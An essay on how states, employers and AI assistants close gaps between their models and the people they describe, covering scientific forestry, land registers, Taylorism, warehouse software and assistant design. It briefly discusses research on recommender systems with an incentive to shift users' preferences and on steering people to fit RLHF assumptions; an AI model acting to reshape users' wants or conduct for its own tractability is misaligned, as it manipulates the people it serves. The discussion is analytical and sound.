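# Making people fit models: what state legibility and algorithmic management suggest about AI assistants

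## Two ways to close the gap between a model and a person

Governments, employers and software companies all work from descriptions of people, and a description can fit a person badly. Suppose a delivery firm plans its rounds with a program that allows three minutes per stop. One driver takes five because she chats at the door with her many elderly customers, so over sixty stops she falls two hours behind. The firm can make the schedule accurate in two ways. It can change the program to allow her five minutes per stop, or it can keep the program as it is and get her to take three, using a countdown on her phone, a bonus for punctual rounds or a talk with her supervisor.

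States faced this choice when they drew up tax rolls and land registers, and factories faced it when they set a time for each task. The same choice has come up again with AI assistants that model their users by observing them. Comparing such different cases requires defining a few terms.

A human model is any description that someone uses to predict or judge a person, such as the three-minute figure, a tax category or the profile that software learns of its user. Refitting closes the gap between model and person by correcting the model, while reshaping closes it by changing the person's expression, conduct or wants. Neither is right in every case. The firm loses something by ending the chat if customers value it, but the supervisor may have a point if people further along the round are waiting for medicine.

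Conformance, a term from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), is how closely a person's observed behavior matches what a model assumes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior, and it needs some assumption about how people arrive at those judgments. Other researchers had looked for a better assumption. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to bring the people judging closer to the assumption by showing them the quantities it relies on, training them to follow it, or rewording the question. They argue that even with a perfect description of how people choose, a developer might want people to choose differently to make the algorithms more tractable.

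Legibility is the degree to which an outside authority can read, count and compare people and their activities from its records. In *The Trouble with the View from Above* (2010), an essay for the online magazine Cato Unbound, the political scientist James C. Scott explains the idea with a road in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which suits both towns. An ambulance dispatcher needs a single name, and on state maps the road is Route 77. Numbering a road changes very little about the people who live on it, so an authority can gain legibility without reshaping anyone. Often, though, the authority also changes what it records. Scott's planners, as the political theorist Jacob T. Levy put it in a letter to Cato Unbound (2010), "reshape (and sometimes break)" the social world to make it more knowable, and to a considerable extent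 they succeed.

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, time, monitor or rate work, or to reward or discipline workers. According to *Algorithmic Management*, a short review of the research, Lee and colleagues developed the concept in 2015 to describe ride-hailing platforms, and later studies extended it to warehouses, factories and shops. In a survey in Spain and Germany, scheduling was its most common use. Most of these systems still depend on human managers, so in a firm like the one in the example, software would probably compute the three minutes and a supervisor would enforce them.

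### Why accuracy does not show which remedy a firm chose

Machine learning has a formal counterpart to the two remedies. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the name "performative" to predictions that influence the outcome they are meant to predict. In a later survey, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, observe that such influence leaves two ways to be good at prediction, which they call learning and steering. Write φ for the model in use now and θ for its replacement. Let D(θ) stand for the data that people generate once θ is in use, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of θ on data D. The error that θ will have after deployment then splits into two parts:

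$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta)=\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))+\big[\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))\big]$$

The term before the brackets measures how poorly the new model fits people as they are, and the bracketed term measures how far deployment moves people toward the model or away from it. A developer lowers the first by learning and the second by steering.

Suppose that the driver on the delivery round takes five minutes under the old schedule, and that the error is the square of the difference between predicted and actual minutes. A new schedule that allows five minutes has an error of 0 on her present behavior, and deployment changes nothing, so the total is 0. A schedule that allows three has an error of 4 on her present behavior. If she learns to meet it, the bracketed term is −4 and the total is again 0. Anyone who looked only at the total error would rate the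 two schedules equally.

Collecting fresh data would not separate them either. The driver now takes three minutes, so a program fitted to her latest stops would give three minutes again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call such a model performatively stable, meaning that it looks optimal on the data its own use produces, and they compare stable points to echo chambers. The firm has also lost information, since it no longer observes any stops where the driver stays to talk. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, find a general trade-off of this kind between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

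But steering is broader than reshaping. D(θ) covers whatever data arrive after deployment, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that the formalism includes no specific mechanism for the shift. The driver might mark a parcel as delivered after three minutes and then chat for two more, which the program would count as driving time. Her recorded stop times would be the same as if she had left after three minutes.

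### Record, expression, conduct and wants

When a model is applied to a person, at least four things can change: the record kept of her, how she expresses herself to the system, what she does, and what she wants. Suppose the model expects a driver's stops to take three minutes. A dispatcher can type "three minutes" into her file, she can press the button that ends the stop before she has finished, she can cut a conversation short, or, after a year of short stops, she can lose her taste for conversation. All four produce the same figure in a table of stop times.

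Changes of record are the easiest to document. In 1427 the Florentine state tried to register the names, wealth and landholdings of its inhabitants, when few Tuscans outside the great families had a family name. One-third of households in the city declared a second name, as did one-tenth in the countryside. Scott writes that for most practical purposes such names stayed "confined to administrative life", and the villages managed without them. A record can still harm people without changing their habits, since being listed on a tax roll may lead to a visit from the tax collector.

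There is good experimental evidence for changes in expression. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, told participants that either an AI or a human would assess them, and asked how they approach tasks. In one of the studies, 1,138 people answered twice, at least four days apart. On a seven-point scale of analytical style, those who expected an AI averaged 5.85 in the first round and those who expected a human averaged 5.60. The gap is small, but when the assessor changed between rounds, the self-descriptions changed too, in both directions. That pattern looks much more like people presenting themselves to an audience than like people acquiring a new way of thinking. De Bellis says in the University of St.Gallen's announcement of the results that "we become what we believe AI wants to see", but the study does not support "become", because the scale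 recorded only what participants reported about themselves.

The French tax on doors and windows, which lasted from the Directory of the 1790s until 1917, clearly changed people's conduct. Assessors counted openings because the count was a good proxy for the size of a house. Peasants then built and renovated their houses with as few openings as possible, which, on Scott's account, did lasting harm to their health. They presumably liked daylight as much as before. The case also shows that a model can change people without making them fit it better. Once peasants were bricking up windows, the number of openings was a worse guide to the size of a house than before.

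Wants are the hardest to observe, and the clearest example is theoretical. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss recommender systems, which choose what a user sees next. In a simple causal model, a recommender that maximizes its total reward over time has an incentive to shift a user's preferences, because some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. They add that having an incentive does not imply that a system acts on it. People's tastes also drift on their own, so to attribute a change to the system, a researcher needs an estimate of how tastes would have drifted without it.

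Evidence about one of the four therefore does not establish the others, because the connections between them can each fail for ordinary reasons. Clerks make false entries, applicants flatter assessors, and workers under pressure do things they would not choose to do. A driver who tells her manager that she now prefers brisk stops may mean it or may only want to keep her job. Developers of AI systems know about this problem. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a desktop assistant that infers a user's intentions from observed activity. Its instructions to the underlying language model include a rule against treating a recurring task as a preference, because someone who files expenses every Friday may not enjoy it or want more of it.

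The distinction also matters for the RLHF experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that they aim to change how people express preferences, not what people value. Their experiments hold the underlying reward fixed, which is a sensible way to isolate expression, but it means the experiments could not have detected a change in what people want.

### The assistants in question

The comparison with states and employers applies to AI assistants that infer a person's goals or habits from behavior and then act on the inference. A chatbot that answers a typed question and keeps nothing has at most a thin model of the person. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a clear example of an assistant with a richer model, set in the video game Minecraft. The player has a house in mind, and the assistant, without being told the plan, infers it from the blocks the player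 places and helps build the house. When the assistant makes the walls too tall and the player breaks one block, it infers the right height and removes the other extra blocks. Training such an assistant requires a human model in the strict sense, a component that predicts how a person will respond to what the assistant does.

Other designs record more of a person's life. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that feeds screenshots to a large AI model, which writes statements about the user and attaches a confidence to each. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system may infer with full confidence that the user is invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. During development, it found one of the researchers a place to rent a suit. Commercial products have followed. Meta's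 assistant Muse, which can act without a request, passed 10 million downloads in a little over a month, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy*.

Most of this is designed to refit the model to the person. The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) learns a general structure of preferences from simulated users, then adjusts to its owner from feedback on the device. But in the theory behind such assistants, the person has a task too. *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (2026) describes the standard setting as one in which the assistant must infer goals from behavior, while "users should legibly demonstrate their goals" to get useful help. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that a human and an assistant that observes only the human's actions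 can learn to work together nearly as well as is computationally feasible. Their proof gives an algorithm for the human as well as one for the assistant. Real users don't follow such an algorithm, so the guarantee applies to them only if they happen to behave as if they did.

### Four views, and what a precedent can carry

Writers who have studied the older cases draw different lessons from them, and four views cover most of the ground:

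- Simplification destroys working knowledge, because a scheme that makes people readable from outside discards the local skill on which its results depended.
- Standardization moves control, because whoever writes down how long a task takes no longer has to ask the person who does it.
- Legibility is worth its cost, because an authority that cannot see people cannot protect them, a point that Brad DeLong makes at Cato Unbound (2010) with late Roman tenants whose landlord kept armed men.
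- Learned models need less simplification, because software that can describe each person separately has less reason to make people alike.

These views can all be partly true, but they differ on four questions of fact. The first is whether standardization loses knowledge that matters for results, as the driver's familiarity with her customers might. The second is whether people who are measured change or only perform for the measure. The third is whether the outcome depends on who can refuse. *Performative Power* (2022) gives a reason to think it does. It shows that a firm can steer people toward data it prefers only as far as it has power over their behavior, and a driver with another job offer is harder to steer. The fourth is whether an assistant gains anything by changing the person it models.

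Historical cases can help with these questions by showing that a mechanism exists and under what conditions it operated. Under the window tax, people altered a proxy that cost them money and was cheaper to alter than the thing it stood for. Researchers can look for the same conditions elsewhere, but they can't learn from a precedent how often the mechanism occurs. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), for example, covers "certain schemes" that failed, as its subtitle says, so it can't be used to estimate how many similar schemes went well.

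Findings from a single workplace can be misleading. *Algorithmic Management* reports that Krzywdzinski and colleagues compared workplaces that introduced wearable devices. In labor-intensive workplaces where workers had little bargaining power, the devices brought standardized tasks, fewer decisions for workers and staff cuts. Where workers had strong bargaining power, the same standardization led to less intense work. The review criticizes the field for generalizing from single cases and notes that most of the evidence comes from platforms and warehouses.

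An assistant is even less like a tax office, and not all the differences favor the assistant. A tax office applies one category to thousands of people and can punish those who resist, whereas the system that Shaikh and colleagues built keeps its statements about a user on the user's own device, where the user can edit or delete them. But an assistant can intervene many times a day at almost no cost, which no assessor could. French peasants also knew exactly what the window-tax assessor counted, while most users have little idea what an assistant infers from their behavior. Users may adapt even so, because participants in the experiments by Goergen and colleagues had not been told what the AI would reward and still adapted to their guess.

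## The view that simplification destroys working knowledge

Scott's core argument in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) is that an official who simplifies a place to manage it can destroy things that the management depended on, and may not find out for decades. He begins with forestry in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, which he treats as a model of what states later did to towns, villages and farms.

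### What the foresters counted

The rulers of these states wanted a steady income from their forests. Until then, foresters had divided each forest into equal plots, one for each year a tree takes to mature, and felled one plot a year, assuming that every plot held about the same amount of wood. But their maps were poor and the most valuable large trees were unevenly distributed, so the yields were a bad basis for a budget. By the late eighteenth century officials also feared that wood was running short, though historians still argue over how real the shortage was.

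Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried counting the trees. His assistants walked side by side through a surveyed sample plot, carrying boxes of nails in five colors, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with the nail for its size. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so subtracting the nails left over gave the count. Mathematicians then used the geometry of the cone to calculate how much saleable wood a standard tree, or *Normalbaum*, of each size contained, and checked their results against real trees.

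In modern notation, suppose the sample plot has area a and the whole forest has area A. If the assistants count n<sub>k</sub> trees of size k, and a standard tree of that size holds a volume v<sub>k</sub>, the estimate for the forest is

$$V=\frac{A}{a}\sum_{k=1}^{5} n_k v_k$$

Multiplying the amount of wood by its price gave the revenue. A chief forester could also use tables of growth by size and age to plan felling years ahead without leaving his office.

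The estimate goes wrong if trees of the same class vary a lot, or if the sample plot is unlike the rest of the forest. A forester can reduce both errors by measuring more trees in more places, or by planting one species in a single year, so that nearly all the trees fall into one class and any plot will do as a sample. German foresters took the second approach on a large scale. They made the forest match their tables by clearing the underbrush, cutting the number of species, often to one, and planting whole tracts at the same time in straight rows. Scott quotes the historian Henry Lowood, who wrote that such forests "transformed the *Normalbaum* from abstraction to reality".

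Accuracy was only part of the motive. Norway spruce is hardy, grows quickly and sells well, and an inexperienced crew could tend uniform rows by following a few written rules. The new forests also made experiments easier, because a forester testing a fertilizer no longer had to allow for differences in age and species. So simplification also produced some knowledge, though it was limited to spruce grown in rows.

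### The first crop of spruce and the later ones

A crop of trees could take eighty years to mature. The first crop reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply, raised the return on forest land and shortened the time between planting and felling. Profits were so high that foresters made little effort to bring back mixed woods.

Peasants lost out much sooner. About three-quarters of the trees in the old forests had been broadleaf species, which people nearby had used for food, firewood, fodder, thatch, bedding, medicines and tanning bark. None of these uses brought the crown much revenue, so the foresters had left them out of their tables, and their loss did not appear in the accounts.

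Timber production began to fall after foresters had planted the second crop. Scott cites the forester Richard Plochmann, who reported that pure spruce stands dropped by one or two quality classes over two or three generations, a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. In Scott's explanation, the first spruce apparently grew so well because they fed on soil that the old mixed forest had built up over a long time. By clearing away dead wood and underbrush, foresters had removed the habitat of the insects, birds and mammals that helped renew that soil. Storms could also flatten trees of the same age and species more easily, and pests that specialize in spruce had an enormous supply of food. Foresters responded by hanging up nesting boxes, reintroducing spiders and raising ant colonies, but they kept planting conifers.

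A loss of 20 to 30 percent is serious, but it is relative to earlier spruce and doesn't show that the third generation yielded less saleable wood than the mixed forest had. The case is therefore better evidence of what people other than the timber producers lost than of failed timber production. Scott's word for the worst cases, *Waldsterben* (forest death), can also mislead, because it came into wide use in Germany in the early 1980s during a scare about a different suspected cause, air pollution.

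The decline is also difficult to treat as a failure of knowledge, because a treasury that foresaw all of it might have planted spruce anyway. At an interest rate of 3 percent, a loss eighty years away counts for less than a tenth as much as the same loss today. Scott partly allows for this, since he blames the foresters' short time horizon along with their narrow view of the forest.

### Surnames, land registers, windows and villages

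Scott says the comparison between forestry and taxation starts to break down because taxpayers, unlike trees, could flee, evade or revolt. So officials had to judge what people would put up with as well as what they owned.

States wanted permanent surnames so that they could connect one person's entries in the tax rolls, property deeds and conscription lists, but people quietly resisted. The Florentine register of 1427 failed largely because Tuscans were slow to cooperate, and many people in the poorest and most remote districts did not take family names until the seventeenth century. Scott also describes a Welshman who gave his name in court as John ap Thomas ap William. His neighbors could tell from this name who his father and grandfather were, but the court had little use for it and made him take the name of his village as a permanent surname.

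The effect of a surname on its bearer depended on why the authority wanted it. In his essay for Cato Unbound, Scott notes that US officials imposed anglicized surnames on Native Americans while issuing property deeds, as part of an effort to seize most tribal land. In Canada, the welfare and health bureaucracies were responsible for a similar campaign among the Inuit.

Land registers could interfere more directly with how people lived. Scott imagines a village in which families farm separate plots in the main season, graze their animals on everyone's fields after the harvest, and redistribute the plots every seven years according to family size. A surveyor who must enter one owner for each plot has to pick someone, and once the courts enforce the entry, that person can refuse to give up the plot at the next redistribution. Scott compares a cadastral map, which records property boundaries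 for taxation, to a still photograph of the current in a river. The map may be accurate when the surveyor draws it, but when the state enforces it, villagers can no longer change their land arrangements as freely.

Standard measures left out information that farmers needed. Small farmers in Ireland spoke of a "farm of one cow" or a "farm of two cows", which was a better guide than acreage to whether a family would eat. A range of four to seven baskets of rice from a plot shows how much the harvest varies, which a ten-year average of 5.6 baskets does not. But local measures also varied widely from place to place. A *pinte* held 0.93 liters in Paris and 3.33 in Précy-sous-Thil. Local elites deliberately kept their districts hard for outsiders to understand, and lords and peasants fought over how to measure what was owed. A uniform measure could protect peasants in those disputes.

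An authority may also have little reason to correct a bad model, as with the French tax on doors and windows. When peasants built houses with fewer openings, the treasury could recover the lost revenue by charging more for each opening. The harm to rural health would not appear as a loss in its tax records.

Tanzania's government went much further by moving the people themselves. Between 1973 and 1976, under President Julius Nyerere, it moved five million farmers and their families into new villages, according to a summary of Scott's account by the economist Brad DeLong in *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots* (1999). Nyerere argued that a scattered population could not have tractors, schools, hospitals or clean water, and that nobody could run a power line to each isolated homestead. His argument is reasonable for pipes and cables. The new villages also made it easier to collect taxes.

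Farmers lost good land and the ability to look after their crops. Officials sent some to poor soils on high ground, and others to sites along all-weather roads where the land was unfamiliar or did not suit their crops. Many now lived too far from their fields to watch over the plants or control pests. Crowding people and livestock together encouraged cholera and animal epidemics, and herders who had to bring their cattle to a single village ruined the pasture around it. Tanzania had to import large amounts of food in the middle of the decade, but drought struck in the same years, so the imports alone are a poor measure of the harm the scheme did.

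The policy also assumed that farmers would come to want what the government made them do. Its defenders thought it might sometimes be necessary to make every farmer in an area plant a certain acreage of a crop "until they realize that this brings them a more secure living", after which compulsion would be unnecessary. Many peasants instead ran away, smuggled, traded unofficially or worked as slowly as they could. DeLong reports Scott's view that this resistance and the weakness of the Tanzanian state made the scheme less destructive than it might have been.

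### Practical knowledge and the work-to-rule strike

A farmer who moves to unfamiliar soil still knows how to farm, but much of what he knew about his old fields is now useless. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for this kind of practical knowledge, which people learn by doing in a particular place and which is hard to write down as rules. He argues more generally for "practical knowledge, informal processes, and improvisation in the face of unpredictability" in a passage of his book that *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) highlights.

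One of his examples comes from a Malaysian village where he did fieldwork. Red ants were destroying the fruit on a well-known mango tree. Its elderly owner, Mat Isa, knew that the small black ants at the back of his compound were enemies of the red ones, and that their queens would lay eggs in the dry, curled leaves of the nipah palm. He left palm fronds near the black ants for several weeks, then carried the egg-filled fronds to the tree. The black ants hatched and drove out the red ones. They left the unpicked mangoes alone, so the crop was saved.

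An agronomist could put part of this knowledge in a farming manual, such as the fact that black ants attack red ants. The manual would be less help in finding the colonies in that compound or judging when the fronds held enough eggs to be worth moving. Mat Isa could check on them every day, which a visiting adviser was unlikely to do.

Formal organizations depend on such knowledge too. Scott's evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers stay at their posts but follow every regulation exactly and do only what their job descriptions require. In a long dispute at Caterpillar, a manufacturer of heavy equipment, workers went back to the engineers' procedures and dropped the faster methods they had devised on the job, knowing that this would slow the work and lower its quality. Following the written procedures would have done no harm if they had fully described the work.

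The same would probably happen at the delivery firm whose program allows three minutes per stop. The schedule may work only because the drivers know which gate sticks and which customer is slow to answer the door. If the firm forbids drivers to change the order of stops, it may lose the adjustments that made the plan look accurate. Scott warns that formal schemes in general rely on informal practices they cannot create, and that strict enforcement can destroy those practices.

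The strike is weaker evidence than it looks, though. Workers in a dispute interpret the rules in the ways that do the most damage, and Caterpillar's engineers might have written better procedures if they had learned the workers' methods. The strike does show that the plant relied on workers using some discretion to run as it did. Researchers have to compare workplaces that allow discretion with workplaces that don't to find out how much it improves results in general, and at which tasks.

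### Four conditions for disaster

Nothing in the argument makes a register or a map dangerous in itself. In Scott's account, a full-scale disaster requires four things at once:

- Administrative ordering of nature and society, which covers the counting, naming and standardizing described above.
- High-modernist ideology, a great confidence that experts with scientific knowledge can redesign a whole society.
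- An authoritarian state that is willing and able to force the design on people.
- A civil society too weak to resist.

Legibility is part of administrative ordering, one of Scott's four conditions, and it gives a government the capacity to intervene. Scott regards it as an ordinary tool of modern government, as necessary to people's welfare and freedom as to a dictator's plans. He accepts that a state sometimes has to take a central role, for instance in vaccination or after a natural disaster. *high modernism and expert knowledge* therefore describes his position as anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific, which seems right. A critic who cites Scott against every census or database leaves out the other three conditions.

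Soviet collectivization met all four conditions. About ten million people died by the high estimates, which Scott thinks newly opened archives have made more credible. In Tanzania, where the state was weaker and peasants could still evade it, the damage was smaller, as one would expect from the argument. The French window tax did lasting harm without any plan to remake society, so the conditions are better read as explaining catastrophes than all the damage that simplification can do.

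In a 1999 review, the political scientist David Laitin objected that Scott's evidence was selective. An author who can draw on all of history and every country, he wrote, will easily find confirming examples. A researcher who studies only disasters can check whether all four conditions were present each time, and so whether they look necessary. To learn whether the four together usually produce a disaster, the researcher would also have to look for governments that met all four and did little harm.

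DeLong asks why Scott did not begin with England, where the farmers of the agricultural revolution experimented systematically with crop rotation and soil nutrients and achieved high, sustainable yields. The English case is a good counterexample to a general distrust of systematic methods. It is weaker evidence against the four conditions, because a farmer could try a rotation on his own land and drop it if it failed, and no ministry imposed one plan on all farmers.

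The cases also have rival explanations. The political theorist Russell Hardin, reviewing the book in 2001, argued that collectivization failed because of bad incentives, not because planners neglected local knowledge. Soviet collective farms had both problems, since the state took much of the grain and also decided what to plant. A farmer with no reason to work hard and no authority to use what he knows will do badly under either theory, so we can't tell from the Soviet case how much each problem contributed.

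### Is this Hayek's argument?

DeLong's main complaint is that Scott presents an old argument without crediting its source. Before the Second World War, Friedrich Hayek and other Austrian economists argued that central planning could not work, because the knowledge needed to run an economy exists only in pieces held by separate people. No planner could collect it all, or give the people on the spot both the freedom and the incentive to use it. DeLong thinks this is also Scott's central theme. He finds six references to Hayek in the book's index but no mention of "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the essay most relevant to that theme.

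Scott's argument overlaps heavily with Hayek's but adds to it. Jacob T. Levy, in *Letters to the Editor* (2010), observes that the policymaker who flattens society so that his policies meet less resistance is far from Hayek's central interests, though Hayek would not have objected to the criticism. Levy finds a closer predecessor in Adam Smith. Hayek's planner fails because he cannot gather enough knowledge, whereas Scott's planner simplifies the forest or the village so that there is less to know. This can succeed for a while. The first crop of spruce did well for eighty years, which an argument that planners never know enough would not explain.

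Scott and Hayek also disagree about markets. Hayek thought prices let people act on scattered knowledge without anyone having to collect it. Scott writes in Cato Unbound that large firms standardize as much as states do, "with the difference that, for capitalists, simplification must pay". According to Henry Farrell's *DeLong, Scott and Hayek* (2007), DeLong reads Scott as a Hayekian in denial and thinks this denial leads Scott to claim, mistakenly, that markets harm human freedom. Farrell replies that Scott's reasons for disagreeing with Hayek are clearly in the book and partly compelling, although he wishes Scott had developed them more explicitly.

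The need for simplification to be profitable is a real check on firms, but only for costs that reach their accounts in time. German forest owners, for example, made money from spruce for about a century. Another contributor to Cato Unbound, the technology writer Timothy B. Lee, gives an example from Hollywood. To make a device that plays the studios' films, a manufacturer has to sign a license that lists what the device may do, which is why most DVD players will not fast-forward through commercials. The license limits customers to a few uses of a film that the studios can monitor and charge for. Lee traces the studios' power to a 1998 copyright law, so his example shows private standardization with the state's help and not what markets would have done alone.

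### Schemes that people bend

The anthropologist Tania Li questions whether any state sees or controls as much as Scott's account suggests. In *Beyond "the State" and Failed Schemes* (2005), she rejects the image of an all-seeing state "up there" that spreads its power outward into places beyond its reach. Social reformers, scientists and nongovernmental organizations also try to govern people, and many of them want to improve people's welfare without any authoritarian plan. The later history of forestry supports her on this point. In Asia, the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations did the most to spread and standardize professional forestry, more in the 1950s and 1960s than Europe's colonial networks had.

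Michael Herzfeld makes a related criticism in *Political optics and the occlusion of intimate knowledge* (2005). He thinks that Scott relies too much on the idea of resistance and underestimates how often officials and local people modify a scheme together. A clerk who lives in the village may know that a rule is unworkable and quietly ignore it. Scott's contrast between planners and locals makes it easy to overlook this practical knowledge inside the bureaucracy.

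Scott's own evidence includes many cases in which people kept state schemes from working as planned. In seventeenth-century France, no community paid more than a third of its assessment for the main land tax. People living near the scientific forests kept grazing animals, gathering firewood and making charcoal there, so the foresters never fully carried out their plans. Scott says the state's categories changed society but never made it fit them exactly. He and his critics disagree more about how much attention such cases deserve than about whether they happen.

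If a scheme works, its written rules may deserve little of the credit, because clerks and farmers have been repairing it as they go. A scheme that fails by its stated goals may still change a great deal, so Li asks what schemes do as well as why they fail. Soviet collective farms, for example, were poor producers, but through them the state could decide what farmers planted, set their real wages, take a large share of the grain and weaken the countryside politically. Scott concedes that the farms served well enough as a means of state control.

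## The view that standardized work moves control to management

Soviet collective farms grew little, but they gave the state control over the countryside. Labor-process theorists, who study how employers get work out of the time they pay for, think that private firms standardize jobs partly to gain similar control over workers. A manager who can't do a job depends on the people who can, and they can use that to bargain over pay and pace. If the firm writes down each step and how long it takes, it can hire someone else for less pay and see who is slow. The routine may then benefit the firm even if it doesn't improve the work.

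### Taylor's stopwatch and Braverman's reading of it

Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American mechanical engineer, believed that most factory workers deliberately worked slowly. He thought they had a good reason, because employers cut the piece rate whenever workers started to earn more. The workers could keep their pace slow because their foremen did not know how long a job should take.

In *The Principles of Scientific Management* (1911), Frederick Taylor proposed using time study to determine how a job should be done and how long it should take. An engineer breaks the job into elementary movements, times several skilled workers at each one with a stopwatch, drops the useless movements and combines the quickest versions of the rest. The engineer then adds time for rest and unavoidable delays. A planning office gives the worker the resulting standard method and time as written instructions.

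Taylor's best-known example comes from Bethlehem Steel, where laborers carried pig iron onto railroad cars. He wrote that one man, whom he called Schmidt, went from loading 12½ tons a day to 47½ by lifting and resting when a supervisor told him to. By Taylor's own figures, Schmidt's output nearly quadrupled while his pay rose about 60 percent, from $1.15 a day to $1.85. The historians Charles Wrege and Amedeo Perroni checked the story in 1974 and concluded that Taylor had embellished much of it.

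Taylor did not see this as a loss for workers. *Principles of Algorithmic Management* (Stark and Vanden Broeck, 2024) points out that he promised efficiency would leave more for owners and workers to share, and that he wanted impersonal rules to replace the arbitrary authority of owners and gang foremen.

Harry Braverman, a former coppersmith, read the same program differently in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). He saw three steps in it. Managers collect the knowledge that workers have built up in their trade. They move the planning of the work from the shop floor to an office, which Braverman called separating conception from execution. They then use their monopoly of that knowledge to control how workers do each part of the job. A machinist who only follows written instructions is easy to replace, so the firm can pay him less.

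Braverman and Scott both describe workers losing the use of their skill, but they disagree about what happens to it. In Scott's account, planners destroy practical knowledge they need and may come to regret it. Braverman argues that the planning office keeps much of this knowledge and the firm profits from the worker's loss. If Scott is right, strict routines should hurt results, but Braverman's argument holds even if they improve results. Field tests of worker discretion are therefore very important to the dispute.

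Braverman said little about workers' resistance. The economist Richard Edwards gave it more attention in 1979, when he called the workplace a "contested terrain". Workers on machine-paced lines have sabotaged equipment, agreed to hold back effort, and found corridors and bathrooms where no supervisor could watch them.

Standard routines also have uses unrelated to bargaining power. They let one shift take over from another and help new workers avoid injury. A firm may standardize a job for all of these reasons at once, so one cannot tell from the routine alone why the firm introduced it.

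### How a warehouse makes picking visible to a computer

Taylor's engineer could watch a worker directly, but a computer can track work only if it arrives as data. In *Surveillance and capture*, the computer scientist Philip Agre argued that firms rearrange what people do so that computers can track it in real time. He called this capture, and contrasted it with a way of thinking about privacy that takes its images from the secret police, who watch people go about their lives.

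Agre's *Changing Places* (2001) divides capture into five stages and illustrates them with a library. The stages apply just as well to a warehouse, such as when a picker has to fetch two tubes of toothpaste from a bin 20 meters away.

1. Analysis. A systems analyst studies how pickers work and reduces it to a few kinds of object, such as bins, items and orders, and a few actions, such as taking an item or reporting it missing.
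2. Articulation. The analyst writes a grammar that generates every permitted sequence of actions. A pick might consist of scanning the bin, scanning each item and confirming the number. If a picker grabs four tubes because she knows that another order for toothpaste is coming, the grammar has no way to represent what she did.
3. Imposition. The firm gets pickers to follow the grammar, through training and discipline or through equipment. A handheld scanner might not show the next job until the picker has confirmed the last one.
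4. Instrumentation. The firm puts bar codes on bins and items, and the scanner sends the time of each scan to a database. The toothpaste pick is now a record with a start, an end and a worker's number.
5. Elaboration. As records accumulate, the firm finds other uses for them. It can trace missing stock, plan staffing, rank the pickers or decide how long the next trip for toothpaste should take.

The picker changes how she works before the scanner records anything, so capture reshapes her conduct to make it legible even if nobody ever uses the record to judge her. This need not harm her, since a system that records where everything is can save her from searching. Agre thought the records would serve good purposes as well as bad ones, and he was mainly concerned with what capture demands of people. A system that imposes more structure on work can do more with the data, but people then spend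 time supplying the data, and may do so carelessly or fight over who gets to see the results.

Designers can avoid imposing a grammar by having the computer guess from rough signs. Agre describes a public display with a camera that treated a passer-by's glance as interest in the topic on the screen. Its designers noticed that people wanted clearer cues so they could control the display deliberately. Agre concluded that guessing becomes a problem once the system's choices matter to people, and that reliable readings require their cooperation. Assistants that infer a user's intentions from screenshots guess in the same way, though with far better software than Agre had in mind. His example suggests that their users may also start adjusting their behavior so the machine can read it.

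### Six ways to control work with software

Kellogg, Valentine and Christin's *Algorithms at Work* (2020) reviews research from several disciplines to work out what employers do with such records. It starts from Edwards's division of control into directing, evaluating and disciplining workers. Employers direct workers largely through the speed of the machine on an assembly line, and through job descriptions and rules in a bureaucracy. The review finds that software gives employers two mechanisms for each of the three tasks.

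| Task | Mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing | Restricting what workers can see or do | Delivery drivers could choose only among the shifts and orders that an app displayed |
| Directing | Recommending a decision | Uber urged drivers to go home after three passengers in a row reported feeling unsafe |
| Evaluating | Recording behavior in fine detail | A warehouse scanner program tracked lateness and searches in the wrong bin |
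| Evaluating | Rating workers | A company combined the opinions of managers, peers and clients into one score per contractor |
| Disciplining | Replacing workers quickly or automatically | Ride-hailing platforms shut out drivers with low ratings and acceptance rates |
| Disciplining | Rewarding the behavior the employer wants, at once and sometimes as a game | A chain of computer stores ran sales contests that an algorithm generated |

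A single device can serve several of these purposes. The warehouse scanner program turned each worker's behavior into a score and alerted a manager if the score stayed low. Small gains can justify the expense. Kellogg and colleagues cite a figure that saving each driver one minute a day could be worth almost $15 million to the parcel company UPS, so drivers' chats with customers can cost a firm of that size a lot of money.

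Amazon's storage system shows how workers can lose knowledge of their own workplace without anyone writing a manual. Older warehouses kept similar goods together, and workers could learn the categories, including ones they disliked. Amazon's software assigned goods to whatever shelf had room, so pickers could not work out where anything was, and could not find it when the software failed. This fits Braverman's view that standardized work moves control to management. But filling every free shelf also makes good use of a large building, so the company would gain from it even if its pickers had no bargaining power to lose.

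Workers sometimes resist such software because they think their own judgment is better. Salespeople at a telecommunications company received recommendations about which customers to approach, with no explanation. They depended on commission and often disagreed with the recommendations, so they only pretended to comply, and the company eventually fired many of them. *Algorithmic management in a work context*, by Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, reports that police officers objected to data systems partly because the systems gave less weight to what officers had learned from experience.

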